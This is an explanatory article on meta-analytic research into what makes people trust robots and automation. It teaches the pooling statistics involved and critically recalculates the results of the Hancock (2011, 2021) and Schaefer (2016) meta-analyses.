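# Meta-analyses of what makes people trust robots, automation and AI

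## What a meta-analysis of trust measures and how it pools studies

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of separate studies of the same question. Since 2011, several research groups have used this method to study trust in machines. They have collected studies in which people interacted with a robot, an automated system or an AI program, and calculated which features of the person, the machine and the situation are associated with higher trust.

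Interest in the subject grew partly out of accidents. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, whose definition of trust many later researchers adopted, describes the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and losing much of the benefit. Researchers call these failures misuse (relying on a machine when one should not) and disuse (refusing a machine that would help), and they suspect that misplaced trust contributes to many cases of both.

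### Trust, reliance and antecedents

Trust, in Lee and See's sense, is a person's attitude that a machine will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance, which some authors call dependence, is acting on the machine's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See distinguish the two using a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may still not use it because there is no time to switch it on or because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies in a paper also titled *Trust in automation* and identified conditions that change how closely trust and reliance are related.

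Another much-cited definition, from the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, treats trust as an intention, the willingness to be vulnerable to another party. In the model in *Trust Us*, a paper on how to define trust in AI, people form this intention by weighing their attitude against the risk they perceive. The difference between attitude and intention matters for pooling because one researcher may ask whether a self-driving car is dependable and another whether the respondent would ride in it, and a meta-analyst will usually count both answers as "trust".

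Most of the evidence is self-reported trust, which people state on a questionnaire or rating scale. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) also list behavioural and physiological measures. They complain that many researchers write their own questions without validating them, so the scales differ considerably between studies.

An antecedent is a factor that researchers think raises or lowers trust. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, sorted the antecedents of trust in robots into human, machine and context antecedents. Human antecedents belong to the user, such as a general propensity to trust or prior experience with such machines. Machine antecedents include performance factors, which concern how well the machine does its job, such as its reliability or false alarm rate. They also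 include attribute factors, which are the machine's other characteristics, such as its personality or how close it stands to the user. Context antecedents, which the earlier papers call environmental factors, lie in the task, team, organisation or culture. Examples are how complex the task is and whether team members share a picture of how the work should go.

Perceived ability, the user's own rating of how competent the machine is, does not fit neatly into this scheme. It is an opinion about the machine's performance, so two people who use the same machine can rate it differently. A study that changes a machine's accuracy therefore tests something different from a study that asks people how accurate they think it is, even if a meta-analysis lists both results under "performance".

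### Two kinds of study

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign 100 people to one of two versions of a decision aid, one that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time. In each trial of *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, a 2025 experiment, for example, participants looked at an image of orange and blue pixels in nearly equal numbers, saw the aid's recommendation about which colour was in the majority, agreed or disagreed, and then learned the right answer. After dozens of such trials, everyone rates their trust in the aid, perhaps from 1 to 7, and the researchers compare the two groups' average ratings.

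In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) had 193 people choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 120 missions, with advice from an aid that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. They also varied how much of the aid's calculation people could see. People with the more reliable aid reported more trust. The researchers counted the aid as unreliable whenever it gave inaccurate information, even on missions where it still recommended the right vehicle, which another laboratory might have counted as successes.

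In a correlational study, the researcher doesn't assign participants to different conditions. For example, 200 nurses who all work with the same medication robot might each fill in a questionnaire about how dependable the robot is and how much they trust it. The researcher then checks whether the nurses who find it more dependable also trust it more. Since the robot is the same for everyone, all the variation comes from the nurses.

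### Effect sizes: r, d and g

Studies use different rating scales, so a meta-analysis converts their results to effect sizes before averaging them. An effect size is a standard measure of how strong a relation is.

The usual effect size for correlational studies is the correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. An r of 0.5 among the nurses would mean that those who score one standard deviation above average on perceived dependability score, on average, half a standard deviation above average on trust.

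For comparisons of two groups, the effect size is d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If people with the 90% aid give an average rating of 5.1, those with the 60% aid give 4.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 1.2, then d = 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. If the ratings also follow a bell curve, about 69% of the people with the better aid would score above the other group's average. In small samples d comes out slightly too large, and g is d with a correction for this. The correction lowers d by about 4% with 20 participants and less than 1% with 100, so for most purposes d and g can be interpreted the same way. Hancock and colleagues treat an r of 0.10 as small, 0.25 as medium and 0.40 as large. The corresponding values for d are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

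Meta-analysts who want everything on one scale can convert. For two groups of equal size,

r = d/√(d² + 4).

For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 0.5 becomes an r of 0.24. For unequal groups of n₁ and n₂ people, (n₁ + n₂)²/(n₁n₂) replaces the 4, as in a code appendix from the Russell Sage Foundation. The approximation is numerically accurate. In an example from the software guide *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a d of −0.72 converts to an r of −0.339, and the correlation calculated from the raw data has the same magnitude to two decimals.

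The meaning of the converted number is less clear. *Converting from d to r to z* (Pustejovsky, 2013) explains that the d from an experiment depends on how far apart the experimenter set the conditions. Suppose trust rises steadily with reliability, and an experiment comparing 90% with 60% reliability gives d = 0.6. An experiment comparing 90% with 80% would then give d = 0.2. The formula converts these to correlations of 0.29 and 0.10, although the people, the machine and the way trust responds to reliability are the same in both. A survey correlation doesn't depend on such a choice, because no experimenter sets the conditions. Pustejovsky thinks combining correlational and causal evidence may be useful only in quite limited circumstances.

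### From the search to the pooled effect

Analysts first search databases, reference lists and sometimes experts' files, then apply inclusion rules. Hancock and colleagues, for example, included only studies that measured trust as an outcome, and excluded those in which researchers had manipulated trust itself. Studies must also report enough numbers to calculate an effect size, and many are left out because they don't.

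The rules for including studies determine what the average describes. Critics often say that meta-analysis mixes apples and oranges. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the standard handbook for medical reviews, reply that this is acceptable if the question is about fruit. An average across studies of bomb-disposal robots and robot receptionists may support a statement about robots in general, but it is a poor guide to either kind.

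Researchers then code each paper, recording the type of machine, the participants, the trust measure, the antecedent and the statistics. This takes judgement. For instance, they must decide whether a robot that apologises for its errors differs from a silent one in performance or in attributes. They must also account for studies that yield several effect sizes from the same people, because treating these as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The number of studies behind a pooled effect is called k, and it can be much smaller than the number of effect sizes.

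The analysts then calculate the effect sizes, setting the signs so that a positive value means more trust. Some also correct for unreliable measurement, because a short or ambiguous questionnaire adds noise to people's scores, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. They divide r by the square root of the product of the two questionnaires' reliabilities. Reliability here means the consistency of a measure, not how often a machine is right. With reliabilities of 0.8 on both sides, an r of 0.30 rises to 0.375. Pooling these values gives a corrected correlation, written ρ. It is nearly always larger than the raw average, so a ρ from one meta-analysis and a plain r from another are not directly comparable.

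The last step is to weight the studies and average their results. Each study has a standard error, which measures how much its result would vary if the researchers repeated it with new people. Analysts usually weight each study by 1 divided by the square of its standard error, which favours large studies. They then multiply each effect size by its weight, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the weights to get the pooled effect. Some analysts weight correlations by sample size instead, which makes little difference.

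### Fixed and random effects, with three studies

Analysts commonly use one of two models to pool studies. In a fixed-effect model, they assume that every study estimates the same true effect, so results differ only because of chance differences in who took part. In a random-effects model, they allow the true effect to vary between studies and estimate its average.

In *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis*, Borenstein, Hedges and colleagues (2010) illustrate the contrast with invented test scores. If 1,600 students from one college sit a test in five groups, all five group averages estimate the same number. If the five groups come from five different colleges, each average estimates a different number, and a very large group at one college can't make up for missing data from the others. With four groups of 200 and one of 800, the large group gets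 50% of the weight under the fixed-effect model and 30% under the random-effects model. Because the large group happened to score high, reducing its weight lowers the pooled average from 100.6 to 100.1.

For example, three trust experiments might each compare a more reliable aid with a less reliable one and find effects of d = 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1. Each effect has a standard error of 0.2, which is roughly what two groups of 50 people produce. Because the standard errors are equal, both models weight the studies equally and give a pooled effect of 0.6, the mean, but they give different estimates of its uncertainty.

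Under the fixed-effect model, each study has a weight of 1/0.2² = 25. The weights sum to 75, so the standard error of the mean is √(1/75), or about 0.115. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, from 0.37 to 0.83. If the three experiments share a single true effect, this interval is the range of plausible values for it.

That "if" is doubtful here, because the results lie further apart than chance would readily put them. Variation beyond what chance in sampling would produce is called heterogeneity. To estimate it, Borenstein and colleagues take each study's distance from the mean, square it, multiply by the weight and add up:

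Q = 25 × (0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25) = 10.5.

If the true effects were identical, Q would be about k − 1, or 2. Here Q exceeds that by 8.5. Dividing this excess by a scaling constant of 50 gives a between-study variance of 0.17. The constant is the sum of the weights (75) minus the sum of their squares divided by the sum of the weights (25). The square root of the variance, 0.41, is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. Many papers instead report I², the percentage of the observed variation that is due to heterogeneity rather than chance. Here it is 8.5/10.5, or 81%, which Deeks and colleagues would class as considerable.

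Under the random-effects model, the analyst adds the between-study variance of 0.17 to each study's own variance of 0.04. The standard error of the mean grows to √(0.21/3), about 0.26, and the confidence interval widens to 0.08 to 1.12. This interval gives plausible values for the average effect across experiments of this kind. Narrowing it substantially would require more experiments. Recruiting more people for the same three would barely narrow it, because even with unlimited participants the standard error would still be √(0.17/3), about 0.24.

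The prediction interval is the range in which the true effect of a new study is likely to fall. Neither confidence interval describes how much the effect varies between experiments, though readers often take the random-effects interval that way. Deeks and colleagues warn against this because, with many studies, the interval around the average can be very narrow even when the effects vary widely. If we treat the mean of 0.6 as known exactly, the prediction interval is 0.6 ± 1.96 × 0.41, or about −0.2 to 1.4. A reader who saw only the mean and its confidence interval of 0.08 to 1.12 would not guess that the next experiment might find a very large effect of reliability on trust, no effect, or even a slight reversal.

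Both the mean and the 0.17 are estimates. Deeks and colleagues' formula allows for the uncertainty in the mean and replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier when there are few studies. For three studies the multiplier is 4.30, and the prediction interval becomes −1.5 to 2.7, which is too wide to be useful. They encourage prediction intervals only when there are about five studies or more. The same multiplier would widen the confidence interval for the mean to −0.54 to 1.74. With three studies, that interval is probably too wide and 0.08 to 1.12 is probably too narrow, and no method resolves the problem. This matters in practice because some trust meta-analyses rest on cells of two or three studies.

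Some papers report a credibility interval, which, like a prediction interval, describes the spread of true effects. It is easy to confuse with a confidence interval because the names are similar.

### Moderators and missing studies

When effects vary across studies, analysts look for moderators, which are features of the studies, such as the type of machine, that change the size of the effect. They either pool subgroups of studies separately and compare the results, or run a meta-regression, which predicts each study's effect size from its features. Deeks and colleagues advise having at least ten studies for each feature. They also warn against the common error of concluding that two subgroups differ because the effect is significant in one but not in the other. The second subgroup may just contain fewer studies, so the analyst has to test the difference itself.

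Moderator tests can also miss real effects because they compare study averages. If every experiment recruits students with an average age near 20, the comparison will show no effect of age on trust, even if age matters a great deal in the general population.

Meta-analyses can also miss unpublished studies. Researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to accept, a clear result than a null one, so the published record may overstate effects. This bias is strongest among small studies, because only a large effect stands out in a small sample. Analysts check for it with a funnel plot, which sets each study's effect against its precision. If no studies are missing, the points should form a symmetrical funnel. A gap where small studies with weak results should be suggests that some are missing. Egger's test checks the asymmetry statistically. The trim-and-fill method adds hypothetical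 studies to restore the symmetry and recalculates the average. A fail-safe number is how many unseen null results it would take to make the pooled effect non-significant. These methods are all indirect, and a lopsided funnel can have other causes, for instance if small laboratory studies use stronger manipulations than large online ones. If small studies do exaggerate the effect, random-effects pooling inflates the average further because it gives them more weight than fixed-effect pooling does.

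### Correlation and cause

Suppose 50 surveys like the one of the nurses give a pooled r of 0.5 between perceived dependability and trust, with a narrow confidence interval. The nurses may trust the robot because they find it dependable, or they may find it dependable because they already trust it and forgive its lapses. A general liking for technology may also raise both ratings. Pooling the surveys reduces sampling error, but it can't distinguish between these explanations, because each survey is consistent with all three.

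In an experiment, chance decides who gets the better aid, so people fond of technology land in both groups in about equal numbers, and a difference in trust beyond sampling error must come from the aid. The d from such an experiment estimates the average causal effect of receiving one version instead of the other, and a pooled d from sound experiments estimates the average of these effects. Both estimates apply only to trust ratings at the levels of reliability the experimenters chose.

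An effect size reported as d does not always come from an experiment. Researchers sometimes measure a trait such as self-confidence, split the sample into high and low scorers, and report the difference in trust as a d, but the result is still correlational. Most evidence on human antecedents of trust is correlational, because researchers cannot assign people an age or a personality.

Comparisons between experiments are also correlational, because participants were randomly assigned to conditions within each experiment but not to the experiments themselves. In an example from Deeks and colleagues, bone-marrow transplants for leukaemia might seem to succeed more often when sibling donors are a certain age. The relevant factor is probably the patient's age, which tends to be close to the sibling's. Similarly, if reliability had a larger pooled effect in robot experiments than in experiments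 with on-screen aids, the difference could be due to the robots, the tasks, the participants, the trust questionnaires or the size of the reliability gap.

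## Trust in robots: Hancock and colleagues, 2011 and 2021

The US Army Research Laboratory funded one of the earliest meta-analyses of trust in machines, a study of trust in robots. Soldiers' experience with robots had been mixed. Hancock and colleagues report that one bomb-disposal unit named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and awarded it Purple Hearts. Another robot, SWORD, went to Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations. It was fully operational, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they did not trust it to behave safely.

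The team published its analysis twice in 2011, as a journal article and as a longer report for the Army. The Army report, *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Human-Robot Trust* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011), gives the same pooled results and lists every effect size behind them. Readers can therefore check the averages, several of which look doubtful.

### The search and the inclusion rules

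Hancock and colleagues searched for papers on robots and trust in psychology, computing and engineering databases, dissertations, Army technical reports and Google Scholar. They also checked reference lists and asked experts from the military, industry and universities for papers the search had missed. From these papers they listed factors that might affect trust, then searched again, pairing "robot" and "trust" with terms such as "false alarm", "workload" and "culture", until they found no new papers.

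A study had to meet four conditions:

1. The researchers measured trust directly, as the outcome of an experimental manipulation.
2. The trust was trust in a robot. Studies of decision aids were ineligible, because robots differ from other automation in how they move, sense and act.
3. Participants watched a robot or interacted with one, which could be physical, virtual or in augmented reality.
4. The paper contained enough statistics to calculate an effect size.

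According to the journal article, the search produced 29 empirical papers. Ten of them supplied 69 correlations and 11 supplied 47 experimental effects, with some supplying both. In the Army report, Hancock and colleagues instead start with 168 papers and set aside 78 about trust in something other than a robot and 42 without data. They then reject 29 empirical papers, 23 because trust was not an outcome and 6 because the statistics were insufficient, which leaves 19. So 29 is the number of papers found in the article but the number rejected in the report. One of these is probably a slip, but it doesn't affect the pooled results.

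Much of the evidence comes from a few papers. A 2008 doctoral dissertation by Ross supplied 26 of the 69 correlations. Ross's dissertation and a short conference paper by Tsui, Desai and Yanco together supplied 24 of the 47 experimental effects. Four papers, including Ross's, contributed to both analyses, so agreement between the correlations and the experiments is weaker confirmation than if they came from separate studies.

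### The published results

Hancock and colleagues pooled the correlations and the experimental effects separately, which avoids the conversion problems that arise when analysts put both on one scale. They report these averages:

| Antecedents | Studies with correlations | Mean r | Experimental studies | Mean d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 0.26 | 11 | 0.71 |
| Robot | 8 | 0.24 | 8 | 0.67 |
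| Robot: performance | 5 | 0.34 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Robot: attributes | 5 | 0.03 | 8 | 0.47 |
| Human | 7 | 0.09 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Environment | 4 | 0.11 | 5 | 0.47 |

The first row is hard to interpret because it averages the relation of trust to everything the studies happened to examine, from a robot's reliability to the user's nationality. The comparison between the other rows made the paper influential. Robot factors have the largest averages in both analyses, and among them performance has a larger average than attributes. Hancock and colleagues conclude that performance is currently the largest influence on trust in robots. They consider this good news for designers, who can change a robot's performance but not its users.

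Hancock and colleagues warn that human factors may matter even though few studies have examined them, and that an average from two experiments may be unstable. They also note that almost all the evidence is self-reported trust, measured once after an interaction.

### Recalculating the confidence intervals

Hancock and colleagues take a confidence interval that excludes zero as confirmation that a relation is "consistent and substantive". Their intervals are too narrow to support this. For the overall correlation of 0.26, the published interval is 0.21 to 0.31. The ten studies had 1,228 participants between them, and the standard error of a single correlation in a sample of that size is about

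(1 − 0.26²)/√1228 = 0.027.

Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.05, and 0.26 ± 0.05 exactly matches the published interval. The interval therefore depends on the fixed-effect assumption that all ten studies share one true effect. The other published intervals also match what sampling error alone would give, to within rounding.

The tables in the same paper show that the assumption is wrong. The variance of the ten study results is 0.14, and sampling error accounts for only about 0.01 of it. Hancock and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that results are homogeneous if sampling error explains at least 75% of their variance. Sampling error explains about 5% of the variance in these ten results and 3% of the variance in the performance correlations.

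A simple way to calculate a random-effects interval is to divide the full variance of the study results by the number of studies and take the square root, which gives the standard error of the average. For the overall correlation this is

√(0.14/10) = 0.118, so the interval is 0.26 ± 1.96 × 0.118, or 0.03 to 0.49.

For the correlation between performance and trust it is

√(0.43/5) = 0.293, so the interval is 0.34 ± 1.96 × 0.293, or −0.23 to 0.91.

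And for the overall experimental effect it is

√(0.26/11) = 0.154, so the interval is 0.71 ± 1.96 × 0.154, or 0.41 to 1.01.

The same calculation works for every category with more than two studies:

| Antecedents | Mean | Variance of results | Studies | Published interval | Random-effects interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correlations (r)** | | | | | |
| All | 0.26 | 0.14 | 10 | 0.21 to 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.49 |
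| Robot | 0.24 | 0.21 | 8 | 0.16 to 0.31 | −0.08 to 0.56 |
| Robot: performance | 0.34 | 0.43 | 5 | 0.25 to 0.43 | −0.23 to 0.91 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.03 | 0.08 | 5 | −0.09 to 0.15 | −0.22 to 0.28 |
| Human | 0.09 | 0.14 | 7 | 0.00 to 0.19 | −0.19 to 0.37 |
| Environment | 0.11 | 0.11 | 4 | 0.02 to 0.20 | −0.22 to 0.44 |
| **Experiments (d)** | | | | | |
| All | 0.71 | 0.26 | 11 | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
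| Robot | 0.67 | 0.15 | 8 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| Robot: attributes | 0.47 | 0.25 | 8 | 0.28 to 0.65 | 0.12 to 0.82 |
| Environment | 0.47 | 0.21 | 5 | 0.23 to 0.71 | 0.07 to 0.87 |

Among the correlations, the interval for every separate category includes zero. The interval for the overall average still excludes zero, but only just. With the small-sample multiplier (2.26 for ten studies), it widens to −0.01 to 0.53 and so includes zero too.

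The performance interval is so wide partly because the published variance of 0.43 is very high for correlations, which must lie between −1 and 1. The individual results in the Army report suggest a lower variance. Averaging the performance correlations within each study gives five values with a variance of about 0.26. With that variance, the interval around 0.34 is still wide, from −0.11 to 0.79.

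The experimental results hold up better. All four intervals still exclude zero, although the one for environment would include it with the small-sample multiplier. The ranking is less certain, because the published average for performance, 0.71, lies inside the random-effects interval for attributes, 0.12 to 0.82. So even if the performance figure were known exactly, the experiments would not show that performance matters more than the robot's attributes.

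### The evidence on performance

The experimental figure for performance comes from two studies, with effects of 0.71 and 0.74. The studies tested different things, so the closeness of these results is less reassuring than it looks.

The first is Ross's dissertation, which contains nine comparisons of higher with lower reliability, with effects that range from −0.08 to 1.12 and average 0.71. Its title, *Moderators of Trust and Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids*, suggests that it studied decision aids, which the meta-analysis excluded, but Hancock and colleagues describe the aids as robots in the Army report.

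Tsui, Desai and Yanco asked how far people would trust a robot as bystanders, and people generally trusted robots that behaved more slowly. Hancock and colleagues classed this as performance because their definition of the category includes a robot's "behavior". A robot that moves slowly near people may well seem safer, but it isn't doing its job better and may be doing it worse. The six effects range from −0.26 to 1.54. Because Tsui, Desai and Yanco did not vary reliability, the experimental evidence in 2011 that people trust a more reliable robot more came from one dissertation.

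The five studies behind the performance correlation of 0.34 include a 2004 paper by Biros, Daly and Gunsch, *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*. In one appendix of the Army report, Hancock and colleagues list it among the papers they rejected for concerning trust in automation, but in another they list it among the papers they included, with five correlations between 0.48 and 0.69. Its title suggests that it concerns automation, as does the title of Daly's 2002 master's thesis on what is probably the same research, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*. Biros and Gunsch were on the thesis's examining committee.

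Another of the five is Tenney, Rogers and Pew's 1998 survey of pilots' opinions about cockpit automation. It contributed one correlation, 0.86, the highest in the data set. An autopilot is not a robot under the definition Hancock and colleagues use to exclude decision aids, and an opinion survey does not measure trust as the outcome of an experimental manipulation.

These two papers have a great deal of influence on the result. The average performance correlations in the five studies are:

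- Tenney and colleagues: 0.86
- Biros and colleagues: 0.62
- Looije and colleagues, on a robot assistant for older adults: 0.20
- Ross: 0.03
- Kidd and Breazeal, on how people perceive a robot: −0.44

Without the first two, the simple average is −0.07. So all the correlational evidence that robots' performance is linked to trust in them comes from two papers that are apparently about other machines.

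The attribute average of 0.03 is also difficult to reproduce. The five studies' own averages are −0.01, 0.12, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.73, and their simple mean is 0.28. A weighted mean can be as low as 0.03 only if Ross's −0.01 gets most of the weight. The appendix doesn't include sample sizes, so readers can't check whether that weighting is justified. A simple average of the studies that clearly concern robots would put attributes ahead of performance, the reverse of the published order. However, three studies on one side and five on the other are too few to establish the reversed order either.

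Reliability may well still matter. It had a fairly large effect on trust in Ross's experiment, and research on automation supports the general idea that people trust a machine less when it fails. The 2011 data on robots add little to that support.

### Averages of effects with different directions

The published mean for human factors in the experiments, −0.02, comes from two studies with effects of 0.01 and −0.88. An equally weighted mean would be −0.44. A mean of −0.02 would require giving the first study about 97% of the weight. The two studies had 202 participants in total, so if weight roughly follows sample size, the second study would have had only about seven participants, even though it compared several age groups. An error in the calculation or the table seems more likely.

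Kidd's 2003 master's thesis found no difference between men and women in trust. Scopelliti, Giuliani and Fornara found in 2005 that young adults trusted domestic robots considerably more than older adults did. These results are best read separately because the two studies measure different things, but Hancock and colleagues instead report "very small effects for human factors".

The 17 correlations between users' characteristics and trust average 0.09, but they also vary widely, from −0.52 for one measure of attitudes towards robots to 0.77 for a personality trait. Seven are stronger than 0.40, whether positive or negative, which Hancock and colleagues classify as large. Positive and negative values cancel out in an average, and the sign of a correlation with an attitude questionnaire may depend on whether a high score means liking or disliking robots. An average near zero is therefore poor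 evidence that users' characteristics have little to do with their trust.

Hancock and colleagues write that the interval for the correlation between environmental factors and trust includes zero, but their table gives it as 0.02 to 0.20. The Army report contains the same conflict. The random-effects interval of −0.22 to 0.44 does include zero, so the statement is right, though not for the reason given.

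The experimental average for environment was 0.47, based on five studies, three of which compared cultures. In one, Chinese participants trusted a robot more than German participants did (an effect of 1.70). In the other two, American participants trusted robots more than Chinese participants did (0.29 and 0.19). All three effects went into the average as positive numbers, so their mean indicates how much groups from different countries differed but not what kind of culture goes with higher trust. The overall average also depends heavily on the comparison with Germany, since the simple average of the other four studies is 0.25.

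Something similar may have happened to the overall experimental effect. Averaging the effects within each of the 11 studies, and then averaging the study averages, gives 0.47. Dropping the minus signs from the study averages first gives 0.71, the published value. The variance also fits this explanation. It is about 0.58 with the signs and 0.27 without them, compared with 0.26 in the published table. For robot factors, the average is 0.56 with the signs and 0.67 without them, and the published value is also 0.67.

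This doesn't prove that Hancock and colleagues dropped the signs, because they weighted their studies and a simple average does not. If they did, an interval that excludes zero means little, because chance alone makes the average of absolute values positive even when no factor has any effect. With the signs restored, the random-effects interval is 0.02 to 0.92 for the overall effect and 0.16 to 0.96 for robot factors. These intervals still support the conclusion that changing something about a robot tends to change people's trust in it, but the estimate of how much becomes very imprecise.

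### The 2021 update

In 2021, Hancock and colleagues at the University of Central Florida and the US Air Force Research Laboratory published *Evolving Trust in Robots*. They extended the 2011 meta-analysis with later studies and compared the new results with the old ones.

Research on robots grew between the two meta-analyses. The update's references include experiments on whether people trust a faulty robot, on robots that assign blame, on a humanoid robot's gaze during a shared task, and on how much a robot reveals about what it is doing. They also include new questionnaires for measuring trust in robots. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues had listed false alarms, training, workload and many other factors that might affect trust as subjects with little or no usable research.

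In 2011 the team found little evidence that characteristics of the user mattered. The main change in the update is that they found human factors significantly related to trust. They also found significant individual factors in the other two categories, robot and context (formerly environment). *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation* describes the update and gives satisfaction with the interaction as an example of a human factor that is now significant. It also reports that robot factors still have more influence than human ones.

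Hancock and colleagues revised their theoretical model accordingly. They kept its three-part division, which they think the new data validate, but changed the list of antecedents within each part. Testing antecedents individually improves on the 2011 approach because an effect of age is no longer averaged with an effect of gender. Finding significant antecedents under each of the three headings does not validate the division, though, because a different grouping of the same antecedents could produce the same result.

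Satisfaction is also hard to classify as a human factor. A user's age or personality exists before the interaction, while satisfaction forms during it and depends on what the robot does. As with the nurses' ratings of their robot, a correlation between satisfaction and trust does not show whether one causes the other, and a robot that works well could produce both.

Citing the update, Alarcon (2021) notes in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a report for the Air Force, that there are few experiments on how a robot's human likeness affects trust. Ross (2008) had examined human likeness more often than any other attribute, with 12 correlations that ranged from −0.29 to 0.17.

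## Trust in automation: Schaefer and colleagues, 2016

People relied on autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers long before robots were common, so there is much more research on trust in automation than on trust in robots. Some of the researchers behind the 2011 robot meta-analysis reviewed this larger literature in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016). It covers automation of every kind, including decision aids, alarms, and vehicle and flight automation.

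In a 2014 Army Research Laboratory report with the same main title, Schaefer, Billings and colleagues explain that automation is a key part of any robot, including unmanned vehicles, so the factors that affect trust in automation may also affect trust in robots. This reasoning fits poorly with the 2011 inclusion rules, which excluded decision aids because robots move, sense and act differently. If those differences matter, a result from cockpit alarms may not apply to robots.

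### The studies and the averages

Schaefer and colleagues pooled two sets of results: 164 comparisons between groups from 30 studies, and 63 correlations from 16 studies. The earlier robot meta-analysis had 69 correlations, so unless the team counted differently, the 2016 set can't include all of them, and the two meta-analyses are at least partly independent.

The 2016 averages still cover only a fraction of the field. Schaefer and colleagues pooled at most 46 studies, fewer if some supplied both kinds of result, while Hoff and Bashir found 127 eligible studies in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013. Hoff and Bashir's criteria were looser because they also accepted studies of trust-related behaviour and did not need to calculate an effect size from each study.

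The table gives the published averages. The third column converts g to r with the formula for two equal groups.

| Antecedents | Mean g, group comparisons | Converted to r | Mean r, correlational studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Automation | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Human | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Context | too few to pool | – | too few to pool |

Schaefer and colleagues call both overall averages medium. The overall g of 0.48 is lower than the averages for automation and human factors, so it cannot be a weighted mean of those two alone. The most likely explanation is that it also includes some context comparisons with weaker effects. Different weights in the separate analyses could also explain the difference.

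### Why human factors look strong in one column and weak in the other

Human factors have almost the same average effect as automation factors in the group comparisons (0.49 against 0.53), but less than half the average effect in the correlations (0.16 against 0.41). The user therefore appears to matter about as much as the machine in the group comparisons, but much less in the correlations.

After conversion, the average for human factors falls by 0.08 between the two kinds of study, from 0.24 to 0.16, while the average for automation factors rises by 0.15, from 0.26 to 0.41. Both changes need explaining, but the high correlations for automation factors account for most of the overall change.

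The drop in the human average could be an effect of study design. Researchers who compare groups often choose groups that are far apart, such as students and pensioners, while a survey usually includes everyone in between. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.16 with trust and both follow a bell curve. Comparing the top and bottom quarters of the population on that trait would give a d of 0.41. Comparing the top and bottom sixths would give 0.48, almost exactly the published average for human factors, so the same weak relation can produce both numbers.

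Measurement error works in the same direction. A personality questionnaire is a noisy measure, whereas an experimenter knows who received training. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of 0.24 shrinks to 0.20, which is half of the drop.

The word "human" may also cover different things in the two sets. Experimenters can assign training, instructions or membership of a group. These manipulations often change what people know about the machine, which may affect trust more than a general trait does. Hoff and Bashir's model distinguishes dispositional trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, from learned trust, which comes from experience with a particular system. A pooled average for "human factors" can mix the two kinds of trust.

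Some manipulations are hard to classify. In several experiments, people warned about a machine's faults did not necessarily lose trust when the faults occurred. An analyst could code the warning as a human factor, because it changes the user's knowledge, or as an automation factor, because it makes the machine more predictable.

Culture is also hard to classify. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a paper that compares trust across technologies, lists it under both human and environmental factors. In 2011, Hancock and colleagues put comparisons between countries under environment. Moving a few of these comparisons to the human category could raise that category's average and leave too few studies of environmental factors to pool.

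Some group comparisons, such as those between nationalities, are also correlational, so the g of 0.49 is an average causal effect only to the extent that it comes from factors researchers assigned at random.

### Opposite effects in one average

Another problem is that the effects differ in direction. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) summarises research on users' traits, which it describes as very limited. In that research, extroverts are more likely to trust automation and neurotic people less likely. Older adults are more likely to trust it than younger ones, and Mexicans trust decision aids more than Americans do. Correlations with opposite signs like these would partly cancel out when pooled, as they did in the robot meta-analysis.

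If the analysts ignored which group trusted more, as may have happened in the robot meta-analysis, differences in opposite directions would not cancel out. Human factors with no average effect could then still produce a mean of 0.49, provided the true values followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.61. The individual experimental results in the 2011 Army report vary more, with a standard deviation of about 0.76 when the signs are kept.

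There is no direct evidence that Schaefer and colleagues coded their comparisons this way, but the two teams overlap.

An average also misses effects that depend on a combination of user and machine. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, women respond more positively than men to flattery by automation, and a picture of a human expert in the interface sways older adults less than younger ones. Neither finding means that one group trusts machines more in general. Older adults' trust in decision aids is also better calibrated, which means it more closely matches how good the aid is. Better calibration can raise trust in a good aid and lower it in a bad one.

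### Why the correlations for automation factors are high

Perceived ability is a plausible reason for the rise in the automation average from 0.26 to 0.41. As with the nurses and their medication robot, people who like an alarm will tend to rate both its reliability and their trust in it highly, and some trust questionnaires ask whether the machine is reliable. An experiment that varies the alarm's actual error rate avoids this overlap. Measurement error can't explain the rise, because noise in questionnaires lowers correlations.

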